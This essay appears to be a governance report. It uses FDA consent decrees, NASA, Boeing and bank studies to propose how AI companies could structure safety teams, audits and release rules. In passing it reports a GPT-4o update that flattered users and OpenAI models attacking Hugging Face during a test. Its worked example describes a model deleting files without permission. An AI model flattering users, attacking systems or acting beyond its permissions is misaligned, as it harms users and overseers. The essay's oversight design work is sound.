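The largest penalty Ranbaxy faced was also a loss of sales. If it submitted another false application, it would give up any claim to six months of exclusive sales for that drug. If a generic version of a drug with $1 billion in annual sales captured half the volume for six months at 80% of the brand-name price, it would earn about $200 million. The maximum fine for the false statement was $3 million. Ranbaxy also gave up its claims to exclusivity on three pending applications as soon as the court entered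 the decree. By August 2012, the FDA had withdrawn 27 of Ranbaxy's generic drug applications at the company's request, according to Gaffney (2012), in *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*.

A chief executive deciding whether to fund a quality unit has more to fear from losing a product than from the daily fine. BioPharm International (2004) estimated that an earlier decree had cost the drug company Warner-Lambert close to $1 billion since 1993 in discontinued products, delayed approvals and repairs. The fine was $10 million, about 1% of that. According to The Gold Sheet's *A decade later, GMP problems cost Schering-Plough another $165 million*, Schering-Plough's factory problems delayed its allergy drug Clarinex by a year and led to a $165 million settlement with shareholders, who had alleged that the company was slow to disclose how serious the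 problems were.

### How long the repairs took

Warnings alone had not fixed the faults at Abbott, which made diagnostic tests. The FDA had concerns dating to 1993, sent a warning letter in 1994, found the same kinds of faults in four more years of inspections, and sent a second warning letter in March 1999 (FDA, 1999). The decree that November made Abbott stop producing almost 300 devices until an outside expert certified its operations and the FDA agreed, according to the Department of Justice's *Abbott Laboratories to Remedy Deficiencies in Medical Diagnostic Devices* (1999).

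Abbott then failed a follow-up inspection, and The Gray Sheet reported in *Abbott Consent Decree Costs Escalate With Failed FDA QSR Inspection* that the lost revenue alone looked likely to approach $1 billion. Abbott's experts certified the plants in October 2003. Two months later, the FDA told the company in *Letter to Abbott Laboratories* (Goodman, Feigal and Taylor, 2003) that its processes substantially conformed to the rules, but that some quality problems persisted and Abbott had only recently begun many of its corrections.

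After six years of failed warnings, Abbott spent four years under a court order and then received a qualified pass. This is the best evidence that a decree can achieve what a warning letter can't. It doesn't show which of the decree's terms mattered, but the $100 million payment was probably not decisive, since Abbott failed an inspection after agreeing to pay it.

The total length of a decree is a poor measure of success, because a decree can require years of audits or compliance after the repairs are finished. Abbott's lasted more than a dozen years, according to BioSpace's *Abbott Laboratories Escapes a Long-Running Consent Decree*, but it required audits for at least four years after the repairs. Ranbaxy could not ask for release until it had complied for 60 months after finishing its repairs. BioPharm International found that only one company in ten years had met all of a decree's requirements,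 which is less discouraging than it sounds because several of the companies under decrees could not have finished so soon. The time until the FDA approves the repairs is a better measure, though it depends partly on how quickly inspectors arrive.

A decree on manufacturing practice required McNeil, the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary that made children's Tylenol, to close its Fort Washington plant until an expert and the FDA were satisfied (FDA, 2011). Its plants in Lancaster and Las Piedras kept running while an expert reviewed some of their records. On 10 March 2015, McNeil Consumer Healthcare (2015) announced that an expert had certified all three plants. Seventeen days later, FDA inspectors cited the Lancaster plant over its process controls and the authority of its quality unit, according to Global Key Solutions' *FDA 483*. An inspector's citation is preliminary, and the plant may have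 been much better than in 2011. But the decree should have fixed problems with the quality unit's authority, and an expert paid by the company had just approved the plant, so it is worth having the regulator inspect as well.

Ranbaxy's record is worse. The decree's factory rules applied mainly to Paonta Sahib and Dewas. For the Toansa plant, which made active ingredients, the decree only required the data reliability office to audit the plant's applications. In January 2014, FDA inspectors found that Toansa staff had retested failed materials until they got acceptable results, without reporting or investigating the failures. The FDA used a clause in the decree to extend it to Toansa and barred the plant's ingredients from drugs for the US market.

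Nobody had required outside certification at Toansa, so the case is not evidence that certification fails. It suggests instead that punishing a company at two plants does not ensure that it will clean up the others by itself. It also shows the value of a clause that lets a regulator add a site without a new lawsuit. Sun Pharma bought Ranbaxy in 2015 and was still dealing with the decree in April 2023, when it told investors that the FDA had ordered corrections at the Mohali plant, including outside certification of batches.

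Companies sign decrees after their worst years, and a very bad year is often followed by a better one, so some improvement would be likely even if the remedies did nothing. Schering-Plough's chief executive, Fred Hassan, said the decree had turned the company into an industry model (The Tan Sheet, *Schering Aims For Long-Term Quality Control With Consent Decree*), but he had an interest in saying so. A fair test would compare similar companies with and without a decree, which is difficult because the FDA does not choose its targets at random.

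We can learn more from peer-reviewed research about inspections than about decrees. In *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (2017), George Ball, Enno Siemsen and Rachna Shah compared FDA inspections of medical device plants with later product recalls. Inspections predicted recalls less well when the investigator had already visited the plant. Familiarity may make an inspector less alert. The Ranbaxy decree allowed the expert who certified a plant to stay on as its auditor for at least five more years, which saves time but risks the same loss of alertness.

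### When patients need the product

A regulator's threat to stop a product is weaker when patients can't do without it. Genzyme temporarily closed its Boston plant in June 2009, a year before the decree, after a viral contamination. The contamination caused shortages of Cerezyme and Fabrazyme, which treat rare disorders that can cause organ damage and death (CHEManager, 2010). Those shortages made it very hard for the FDA to close the plant again. The decree let Genzyme keep making both drugs there, with an outsider reading the records.

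Abbott controlled 40–50% of the world market for one major type of diagnostic test, so withdrawing products hurt its customers too, according to In Vivo's *D-Day for Abbott*. The FDA gave laboratories 30 days to replace most of the tests it was stopping and let Abbott keep selling tests for HIV and hepatitis in donated blood.

In each case, the regulator replaced the ban with closer checking and a claim on the revenue. At Schering-Plough, an outsider had to approve the full record of each batch of medically necessary drugs until the company proved its process was reliable. The company could not stop making these drugs without the FDA's approval or a year's notice. Without this rule, it could have threatened a shortage to get easier terms.

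### Compliance officers and bonuses

Most corporate integrity agreements deal with marketing and pricing rather than factories. The Office of Inspector General at the US health department negotiates these agreements, which usually last five years. In return, it does not exclude the company from Medicare and Medicaid, whose business few drug companies could survive losing.

A standard term bars the company from having its compliance officer report to the general counsel or the chief financial officer. The general counsel has to defend the company and may prefer to keep awkward findings out of writing, while the chief financial officer is responsible for the quarter's revenue. The compliance officer normally reports to the chief executive and may go directly to the board at any time.

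This stops two executives with a conflict of interest from filtering the officer's reports, but the chief executive still can, and usually cares about revenue as much as the finance chief does. Cidra's quality staff allegedly had a separate chain of command that achieved little. The agreements have not reliably prevented repeat offences either. Pfizer signed one in 2004 and another in 2009, when it agreed to pay $2.3 billion over illegal marketing. Some of that marketing took place while the first agreement was in force, though Pfizer might have behaved worse without it.

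GlaxoSmithKline's 2012 agreement went further on pay. It accompanied a $3 billion settlement over the company's marketing of several drugs and its failure to report some safety data. The agreement required a scheme that let GSK recover annual bonuses and long-term awards from senior executives, including those who had left, if they or their subordinates engaged in significant misconduct. GSK also stopped paying US sales representatives according to individual sales targets.

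Recovering pay makes a manager less willing to take a large bonus now and leave the consequences to a successor. But the company has to enforce the rule against its own executives, and misconduct may take years to prove. Changing the bonus rules in advance is simpler. Compliance terms that the Department of Justice published for Sanofi US exclude sales of Seprafilm, a surgical product, from incentive pay if those sales may indicate promotion for an unapproved use. Sales representatives therefore earn no bonus on those sales, and the company has no money to recover later.

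### Making one person answerable

In 1975 the US Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, president of the supermarket chain Acme Markets, over a rat infestation at a food warehouse in Baltimore. Park worked in Philadelphia and had delegated sanitation to others. Under the resulting Park doctrine, an executive can be guilty of a misdemeanour if he had the authority to prevent or correct a violation of food and drug law and failed to do so. Prosecutors need not prove that he intended the violation or took part in it. He can defend himself by showing that he was powerless to prevent it.

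Park's fine was $250, but some later executives have gone to jail. Marc Hermelin, the former chief executive of KV Pharmaceutical, pleaded guilty in 2011 after the company sold oversized morphine tablets, and a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior checks less when a well-informed subordinate brings her acceptable proposals. The doctrine counteracts this by giving her more reason to check, since she can be convicted for a violation she never heard about. How much more depends on the chance of prosecution, which is low. Prosecutors charged no executives at Ranbaxy, where the evidence was far stronger than in the rat infestation case.

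Decrees create a milder form of personal responsibility. Abbott's named its chief executive, and McNeil's named the heads of quality and operations. Dale Adkisson, Ranbaxy's head of quality, and Ronald Branning at Genzyme both became defendants even though they joined after the alleged violations, because the point was to bind whoever held the job. A head of quality who is under a court order can tell a chief executive that releasing a batch might put them both in contempt, which is harder to dismiss than a professional opinion.

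European Union Directive 2001/83/EC requires every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, whose education and experience meet legal standards. Before a batch goes on sale, a Qualified Person must certify in a register that the company made and checked it according to the law and the drug's approved specification. Member states must make sure that Qualified Persons do their duty, through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and can suspend one who faces proceedings for neglecting it.

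Suppose a plant manager wants a Qualified Person to sign on Friday, although an investigation is unfinished. An ordinary employee who refused could miss out on a promotion, and would probably face no consequences for signing. A Qualified Person could lose her profession by signing. The manager can look for someone else, but any replacement must meet the same legal standards and faces the same risk. The law therefore gives her a personal reason to refuse, although the company still pays her salary.

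However, a Qualified Person can only judge a batch on the available evidence. In 2018, European regulators recalled blood pressure medicines containing valsartan after finding that an ingredient from the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai was contaminated with NDMA, a probable carcinogen. The company had changed its production process in 2012. The specification did not include a test for NDMA, so Qualified Persons certified batches of these medicines for years, despite being independent of the sales department. The law was designed to protect a Qualified Person who has found a problem and is under pressure to ignore it, and this case doesn't show how well it does that.

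### Grading the remedies

In this table, "supported" means outcomes give some reason to believe a remedy works. "Plausible" means the mechanism makes sense but the outcomes are mixed or missing. "Unsupported" means there is little reason yet to rely on the remedy.

| Remedy | Weakness it targets | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shipping until an outside expert and the regulator approve | Overruling the quality unit | Supported | Abbott's plants passed after years of failed warnings |
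| Outside review of each batch or failed test | Convenient explanations and missed problems | Plausible | Sound for honest records, weak against forged ones |
| Data office with a veto and a duty to inform the regulator | Managers suppressing findings | Plausible | Nobody has separated its effect from the rest of the Ranbaxy decree |
| Payments that rise with sales | Profit from delay | Plausible | They fit the incentive, but other terms applied too |
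| Large payment at the start | Profit from past violations | Unsupported as protection | Abbott still failed an inspection |
| Compliance officer outside legal and finance | Filtering by conflicted executives | Plausible | Pfizer offended again, and the chief executive keeps control |
| Recovery of executive pay | Short-term bonuses | Unsupported | The company enforces it against itself |
| Criminal liability for executives | Wilful ignorance | Plausible | Strong incentive, rare prosecutions |
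| Qualified Person | Pressure on the person who signs | Plausible | Real personal stake, but no help with unknown hazards |

The one "supported" grade is for the finding that an expert, a regulator and a plant closure together get plants repaired. The evidence that repairs last is weaker. At McNeil, the expert's certificate alone did not prevent new citations.

### What carries over to AI companies

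Outside certification works best with a fixed specification. An expert can tell whether a tablet contains the right dose, but there is no agreed limit on how much help a model may give a hacker, so an outsider who certified that a model was safe would mostly be giving an opinion. She could still certify that the company had run the tests it promised, on the version it planned to release, and that the summary matched the raw logs. Similar questions of fact were the ones that mattered at several drug manufacturers.

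Batch review and the Qualified Person depend on discrete batches. A new model is roughly comparable to a batch, but after launch a company may change the model's system prompt, add a tool or update it several times a month. The update that made GPT-4o flatter users was one such change. A person who signs only for major launches would miss many of these changes, and one who has to sign for all of them may stop reading what they sign. Release approval also doesn't cover internal use. Unlike a drug batch in a warehouse, a model can cause harm before anyone has to approve its release, as OpenAI's models did when they attacked Hugging Face during a test.

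How well a duty to report disputes works depends on who receives the report. The FDA could enter Ranbaxy's plants without notice, copy its records and interview its employees, so a report of a dispute could lead to an inspection. An outside evaluator of an AI model generally sees only what the company has agreed to show. An AI company can copy the clause by requiring its evaluators to tell the board about any dispute within 15 days, and by sending their reports to the board and management at the same time. This takes little effort and would make it harder to suppress a finding. But Ranbaxy's directors heard all of Kumar's evidence, and the company still didn't act until a regulator forced it to.

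Penalties and stop orders depend most on the courts. Ranbaxy had to obey an FDA order even while challenging it in court. An AI company that promises to pause can usually rewrite the promise, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A company can also name one employee who must sign each release, but if that employee has no legal duty and no licence to lose, an executive can replace her with someone more willing. She would have much weaker grounds for resisting a manager's pressure than someone with the same title at a drug factory.

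An AI company could adopt the rules on reporting lines and bonuses without a specification, an inspector or a court. It could bar its head of safety from reporting to the head of research, for the same reason that a compliance officer may not report to the finance chief, and could stop basing launch reviewers' bonuses on launch dates. It could also copy how regulators handled indispensable drugs. If executives say that customers depend on a model too much to withdraw it while testers investigate a fault, the company can keep it running under daily outside review until the testers finish.

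## Deciding where the safety function reports and who controls its money and staff

No law specifies where an AI company must put its safety function, so the company decides. It can embed the testers in the research or product teams, run them as a separate team under the chief executive, or keep them separate and also have their leader report to the board of directors.

| Arrangement | What the team sees | What it can stop | How it tends to fail |
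|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded in research or product | Unfinished models, raw logs and the developers' private doubts | Small problems, early, by persuading colleagues | Its manager wants the launch, and testers adopt the developers' idea of a normal result |
| Separate, under the chief executive | Its own test results and whatever the developers hand over | Any launch, if the chief executive agrees | The chief executive has promised customers or investors a date |
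| Separate, with a line to the board | Much the same, since the line leads to directors and not to logs | Any launch, if the directors act in time | Directors meet a few times a year, rely on executives for information and may prefer the revenue |

OpenAI moved towards the embedded arrangement in July 2026, when it put its safety teams under an executive who also runs research. Embedded testers can catch problems while they are still easy to fix, but they can't make anyone act on what they find.

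### Independent, but also involved

David Woods, who studies how complex systems fail, advised the investigation into the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia. Congressional staff who were checking NASA's reforms later asked him how to design a safety office that would work. Woods (2012) answered in *How to design a safety organization* that the office had to be independent, involved, informed and informative.

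An independent safety office challenges senior managers' assumptions about risk. An involved office takes part in everyday decisions, such as setting technical standards, granting exceptions to them and defining what counts as an anomaly. An informed office finds out how people really work, which may differ from the written procedure, and an informative office uses that knowledge to direct repairs where they are needed.

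Woods pointed out that these requirements conflict. The conflict between independence and involvement is the easiest to see. A tester who helped the developers choose a filter has a stake in its passing, while one who never meets them judges it without preconceptions but misses what they know. Woods warned that a safety office that has influence only with senior management can lose touch with the work, and that managers who feel threatened by it may keep it busy "tabulating irrelevant counts".

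He called another problem "cold water and an empty gun". The safety office raises a question that stops work (the cold water), but when the engineers ask how to fix the problem without missing every deadline, the office has nothing to offer (the empty gun). After a few such meetings, the engineers stop inviting the safety staff.

Woods therefore wanted the office to have substantial resources for helping others. An AI company could give its safety team several engineers and some computing time to lend to developers whose filter has just failed a test. The developers would probably accept a hold more readily from a team that also helped them. Woods also wanted the office's money to come from outside the management it questions, and people outside the normal chain of command to choose its leaders and hold them to account. He admitted that this meant asking executives to pay for a group whose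 job was to doubt them, and that safety spending matters most when a company is least able to afford it.

Woods based this on accident reports and research into decision-making, and did not compare organisations that met his requirements with those that didn't. But his argument explains why neither embedding nor separation is enough. Embedding keeps a team involved and informed but makes it less independent, while separation makes it more independent but leaves it less involved and informed, which limits what it can do with that independence.

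### NASA's separate safety office

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) blamed NASA's organisation as much as the foam, and traced decades of attempts to make the agency's safety staff independent.

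After three astronauts died in the Apollo 1 fire in 1967, Congress required NASA to set up separate safety offices, but their funding remained tied to the programmes they oversaw. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority throughout NASA, whose head would report to the agency's administrator. NASA created the office that July. Its head reported to the administrator but did not get the direct authority, and safety staff elsewhere in the agency still relied on the programmes for money. Government auditors objected to this funding in 1990, and NASA had not changed it by 2003.

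By the time of Columbia's last flight, NASA's safety chief had reported to the top of the agency for 17 years without gaining control over shuttle safety. At the Johnson Space Center, the head of the shuttle safety division advised the shuttle programme and carried out a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was reviewing his own work. During the flight, engineers assessing the foam strike asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, and programme managers refused. Safety staff said little in the meetings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that safety staff could either rubber-stamp the programme's analyses or argue in meetings where "the other side almost always has more information and analytic capability".

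The board recommended an independent technical authority, funded by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. In Woods's terms, it would be involved as well as independent, because it would own the technical standards, be the only body able to waive them, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

The board pointed to organisations that already worked in a similar way. The US Navy's reactor programme, whose director serves for at least eight years, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without an accident. The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force and faces no schedule or cost pressure, reported in one of its own briefings that 2.9% of the launches it checked had failed, against 14.6% of commercial launches. The two groups may have differed in their rockets, payloads and budgets. The board also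 chose successful organisations to study, so it could not tell how often independent checkers fail.

NASA first responded by giving senior engineers personal "warrants" over particular systems and disciplines. It paid for their work from a central pool, barred them from reporting to programme managers, and gave them equal standing with those managers on human safety. It also set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which NASA described as providing independent testing, analysis and review.

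After about a year, a new NASA administrator began moving the warrant holders' authority back to working engineers in the existing engineering departments. Programme managers still could not change the safety requirements, and disputes could still go up a separate chain to the administrator. Before a flight, the engineers certified that the requirements were adequate, the programme manager certified that the programme had met them, and the safety staff certified that the manager had complied.

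The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew before it retired in 2011. This is weak evidence that the reforms worked, because NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was about 67%.

Technical staff also remained under pressure. In June 2024, thrusters failed on Boeing's Starliner capsule as it carried two astronauts to the International Space Station. Aerospace America reported in February 2026 that, according to a NASA-appointed investigation team, NASA had at times overridden technical concerns about the capsule because it wanted two companies able to carry crews. The same month, NASA's safety advisory panel stressed the need for strong and independent technical authority as commercial companies took on more of the agency's work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS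 aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026).

### Boeing's embedded inspectors

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorizes some Boeing employees to act on its behalf, for example by confirming that an aircraft meets the required standards. These employees know the aircraft and the factory far better than a visiting inspector could. They can refuse to sign, but they work for the company whose aircraft they are checking.

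In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who responded said they perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it, according to a House of Representatives committee's 2020 report on the 737 MAX crashes. Boeing later changed who managed them. In February 2024, an expert panel appointed by the FAA found that the change had made interference harder but still left room for retaliation, particularly through salaries and the ranking Boeing uses to decide whom to furlough first.

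In September 2025, the FAA proposed $3.1 million in penalties for alleged violations between September 2023 and February 2024. Most concerned Boeing's quality system. The agency also alleged that, after one of these authorised employees had decided that a 737 MAX did not comply, another Boeing employee pressed them to sign it off so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. The proposed penalties total well under a tenth of the price of one such aircraft. Two weeks after proposing them, the FAA said it would again let Boeing issue final airworthiness certificates for some of its new aircraft.

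If the allegation is right, embedding achieved its purpose of putting the inspector where they could notice the problem and giving them the legal power to refuse, but it did not protect them from a colleague who had a delivery date to meet. An AI company that embeds its testers should therefore ensure that nobody responsible for the launch controls the testers' pay or job security.

### What the bank studies add

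NASA and Boeing are single organisations that people studied because something had gone wrong. Researchers can compare many banks, including ones that did well.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored large US bank holding companies on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among its five best-paid people and earned more relative to the chief executive. An experienced, active risk committee on the board also raised the score. They measured tail risk, the danger of rare, very large losses, by the average return on a bank's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year.

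Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during the crisis. From 1995 to 2010 as a whole, higher scores were also followed by lower tail risk.

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid, 2012) found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and return on equity during the crisis than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. More conventional measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse results.

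Both studies are correlational. A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also refuse to buy risky mortgages, and its bank would then do better regardless of whom the officer reports to. Ellul and Yerramilli's score also combines status, pay and committee work, so a company can't use it to decide which of the three to copy.

AI companies also differ from banks in who bears the harm. When a bank's loans go bad, its shareholders lose money, so they have good reason to want a strong risk officer. If an AI model helps someone attack a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. The studies give modest support for a reporting line to the board, but they are weaker evidence of what directors will do when the risk falls on people other than shareholders.

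### Proposals for internal audit

Schuett proposed that AI companies have internal auditors who would tell the board how far to trust the head of safety's assessment. They could check whether the tests had missed a capability, whether people with an interest in the launch had played down a bad result, and whether the company was following its own safety framework. He conceded that audits would slow the company down and that few people understand both auditing and AI.

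*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out three options for what auditors could examine. The first is the models themselves, including whether dangerous-capability tests are valid. The second is the systems around the models, such as access controls, logging and the security of the weights. The third is governance, meaning who decides on a release, how staff escalate a concern and who can override a safety control. Audits of models give a board the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay current longer, though a company can have excellent procedures that its staff ignore. Equifax, a credit agency, had risk registers and written incident policies before its 2017 data breach, but it failed to patch known weaknesses.

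A company worried about independence could start with governance by having an auditor check who signed off on each of the last ten launches, when the raw test results arrived, and whether that person had opened them. The auditor would need patience more than expertise in machine learning.

Companies in other industries typically audit high-risk areas once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so about three releases could pass between annual audits. They suggest annual audits for governance and stable systems, more frequent audits after a serious incident, rapid reviews of six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens, and automated checks where the evidence changes daily. A rapid review would still take too long to stop a launch only days away, so auditors are better placed to identify a pattern of bad decisions than to prevent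 a particular one.

An auditor can learn from policies, organisation charts and written procedures what the company intends to do and whether its controls could work. To find out whether they do work, she needs interviews, incident records and sometimes system logs or the model itself. More access makes theft or leaks more likely, so Gomez and colleagues propose isolated workspaces, time limits and monitored sessions. OpenAI used similar limits when it let Apollo Research read the internal reasoning of its o3 and o4-mini models. If the company still refuses access, the auditor should report that she can give only limited assurance.

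The company can employ the auditors, hire an outside firm or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal head of audit who brings in specialists, because the most sensitive material can then stay with employees. But a former safety tester should not audit controls she recently helped design, and a firm that also sells the company consulting has an incentive to soften its criticism.

AI companies have adopted parts of this. The EU's code of practice asks signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage serious risks and to have the results reported to the board or an equivalent body, but it doesn't specify who should do the work. When Schuett looked at public information in 2024, no leading AI developer seemed to have an internal audit function. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking these companies' governance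 or their compliance with their own frameworks. They did find something close to the mixed model at Anthropic, where an internal team and then METR reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's answers to a detailed list of assumptions and did not itself inspect most of the sensitive evidence.

Large listed companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft have long had internal auditors, and the New York Stock Exchange requires newly listed companies to set up an internal audit function within a year. OpenAI could therefore gain one if it lists on that exchange in its planned public offering. But auditors hired to check revenue figures won't look at model releases unless the board tells them to.

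### Who hires, dismisses and pays the head of safety

A head of safety who formally reports to the board will still hesitate to oppose the chief executive if he can dismiss her. A board committee should approve her appointment, dismissal, pay and annual review. The chief executive can propose candidates and comment on her work, but should not be able to remove her alone. The committee should record its reasons if it dismisses her. A fixed term of perhaps four years would also help, because a dismissal halfway through would need explaining. Similarly, developers can comment on an embedded tester's work, but the head of safety should decide the tester's pay and promotion.

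Shares are harder to deal with. Suppose the head of safety holds $3 million in shares that have not yet vested, meaning that she loses them if she leaves too soon. She expects a hold to cut their value by 2%. The hold would then cost her

$3,000,000 × 0.02 = $60,000

of her own money. If she also thinks that the hold would raise her chance of being dismissed before the shares vest by five percentage points, that adds an expected loss of about $150,000. In this example, protecting her from dismissal matters more than protecting her from the share price.

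Shares can also make her more careful. If a disastrous launch would cut the price by 30%, she would lose $900,000. Leaving dismissal aside, a hold that would cost her $60,000 is then worth it to her financially if the chance of the disaster it prevents is greater than 60,000 ÷ 900,000, or about one in fifteen. But she may well think that a model with a one in thirty chance of causing a disaster should be held, and her shares would give her a financial reason to release it. They also give her no reason to prevent harm that nobody traces back to the company.

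The simplest remedy is to pay her in cash, in amounts and on dates that don't depend on launches. That is expensive for a young company, and good candidates may turn down a job without the chance of a large gain. A compromise is to pay her the value of her shares, using their average price over two years. If the hold lowers the price for only one month of the 24, her loss falls from $60,000 to $2,500.

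Any bonus should depend on the quality of her work, such as whether she found problems before users could. Paying her for each hold would replace one bad incentive with another. Her total pay should be close to that of other senior executives, since colleagues tend to treat pay as a sign of who matters.

### Protecting the budget and access to evidence

OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power to Superalignment failed partly because nobody could say how much the team should have had in any given quarter. It would be better to promise the safety function at least 5% of the computing time the company uses each quarter. If the company uses 10 million chip-hours, the team gets at least 500,000, and that minimum rises as the company uses more. Someone outside research should report to the board how much the team actually received. The 5% is only an illustration, and a company could set its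 own figure by adding up the computing time needed for the tests it has promised to run, plus a reserve for tests that go wrong.

The staff budget needs similar wording. Since resignations can cancel out new hiring, as they allegedly did at Cidra, the company should commit to keeping a set number of testers on staff. The head of safety should be able to replace someone who leaves without asking research for permission. She should also be able to spend part of her budget helping developers with repairs, which would address Woods's empty-gun problem.

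Testers need their own accounts for reading raw logs and running the exact model version the company plans to release, as well as versions without the usual filters. They rarely need to copy the weights, so the company can let them run tests through a secure system. That system should record each refused access request and the reason for the refusal. The auditor should see the list, because several refusals shortly before a big launch, such as seven in a month, would be worth asking about.

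### A recommended arrangement

On this evidence, the best arrangement combines embedded testers, a separate head of safety and an auditor. The testers work beside the developers from early in the model's training, but the head of safety hires them and sets their pay. She judges whether the finished model is safe and has no responsibility for building or selling it. She works with the chief executive day to day and can take a dispute to the board committee that appoints her. The auditor reports to the board and checks whether the company follows this arrangement.

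No study has tested the whole combination, and each part can fail. Testers who spend two years with the same developers may start to think like them, and the head of safety depends on what the testers tell her. She should therefore move testers between projects and have someone else repeat a few of their tests. The auditor may also grow too close to management, as Schuett warned.

A small company can afford a version of this. Suppose it has 60 employees who cost an average of $400,000 each, or $24 million a year. Two embedded testers would cost $800,000, a head of safety $600,000 and a part-time outside auditor $150,000, or $1.55 million in total, about 6.5% of staff costs. The company would need the testers anyway, so the separate head of safety and the auditor add $750,000, or about 3%. The company will also move more slowly, because some disputes will have to wait for a director to read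 the evidence.

The British digital bank Monzo shows how such a company could build up its audit function. According to Gomez and colleagues, Monzo outsourced all of its internal audit work in 2018, then used both outside and internal auditors, and had moved most of the work in-house by 2024.

A company of 15 people probably can't employ a full-time head of safety. It could give the decision to an outside director or to its head of security, provided that person has no launch target and sees the raw results. Either will know less about the model than a specialist would, and may need to hire one for a few days before each major release.

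The head of safety's reporting line to the board is weakest where a founder controls enough votes to replace the directors. If that founder is also the chief executive, a head of safety who bypasses him has to appeal to directors he can choose.

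## Writing a release rule and limiting who can override it

A release rule sets out what a launch requires, and the company agrees to it before anyone has committed to a launch date. Without one, a head of safety may lose an argument about a launch even if she reports to the board, controls her own budget and can read the logs.

### What the rule has to settle

The rule starts with a list of the events that need a decision, including public launches and the other ways a model can reach users. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* describes testimony by Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, that Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing search in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. She didn't think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under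 the microscope*, that the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

The list should therefore include releases through partners, updates that change a model's behaviour, and new tools that let a model do more, such as send email. It should also include events that nobody outside the company sees: the first time employees use a new model in their own work, any test with the usual safeguards switched off, and the start of a large training run. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model mentions "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", which means employees cannot use such a model until it has passed tests of whether it behaves as intended. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and EU law, covers internal use only in some cases, so a company shouldn't assume that a policy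 written for regulators will be enough as its release rule.

The rule also needs to specify the evidence required for a release decision. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then assesses the remaining risk before making a recommendation. A company also needs to set the pass marks before anyone sees the results. These should be specific, such as a limit of two unauthorised actions in 200 tasks, because people can argue for weeks about whether a model's behaviour is "acceptable".

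The testing period should start when testers can run the exact version the company plans to release, with working accounts and logs. If the developers retrain the model during this period, testers should restart any test that the retraining could affect. Otherwise, delays in development shorten the testing, as happened before several of OpenAI's launches.

A missing test should count as a failed one. If it counts as neutral, the product team gains whenever a test breaks or starts late. If the missing test is unimportant, an executive can approve the release as an exception, as she could after a failure.

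The rule also has to name who can place a hold, because during training there may be no time to find a senior manager. Under the system OpenAI described in August 2026, the most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are "expected to pause the activity". Pausing when uncertain is the right default, although "expected to" leaves some room for a team that wants to finish its run to continue.

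The head of safety should lift a hold once the model has met the hold's conditions. Anyone else who lifts it is overriding her, and the rule should name the people who may do so. Those people should not be able to delegate the decision to the head of product.

Finally, the company has to write down what happened, preferably the same day, because one page written then is more useful than a long account written after an accident. The record has to include the result in the testers' own words, the conditions of the hold, who made the decision and why, what that person had read, and who disagreed.

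### One release under three rules

Suppose a company has a new model ready on 1 June, and a rival will launch a similar one on 11 June. The company's model has failed one test. It did something it had no permission to do, such as deleting a colleague's files, in six of 200 office tasks, and the limit was two. The developers expect to fix this by 8 June, and a retest would take two more days. A second test checks whether the model helps untrained people plan a biological attack. Testers have completed 12 of its 30 sessions and need until 19 June to finish. The developers' fix is small enough that the second test won't have to start again. The head of safety wants to wait for both results.

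Under the first rule, the safety function only advises. The head of safety sends a memo. The head of product tells the chief executive that the six failures came from contrived tasks and that 12 sessions on biology have found nothing. The company launches on 4 June, a week before its rival. The file contains the memo and a line from the minutes:

> Safety concerns noted. Launch approved.

The company can truthfully report that nobody overrode a hold, because there was no hold. If customers start losing files in July, an auditor could see that the head of safety objected, but not why the chief executive disagreed.

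The second rule lets the head of safety place a hold, which the chief executive may override in writing. Doing nothing now means that the model stays where it is. The chief executive reads the results herself because she will have to sign. She doesn't want her name on a failed test that a week's work might fix, so the developers make the change, and on 10 June the model takes one unauthorised action in 200 tasks. That evening she overrides the rest of the hold:

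> I am releasing before the biology test is complete. We found no meaningful help from the model in the first 12 sessions. The model will refuse detailed biology questions until the other 18 are done. The head of safety disagrees, and her reasons are attached.

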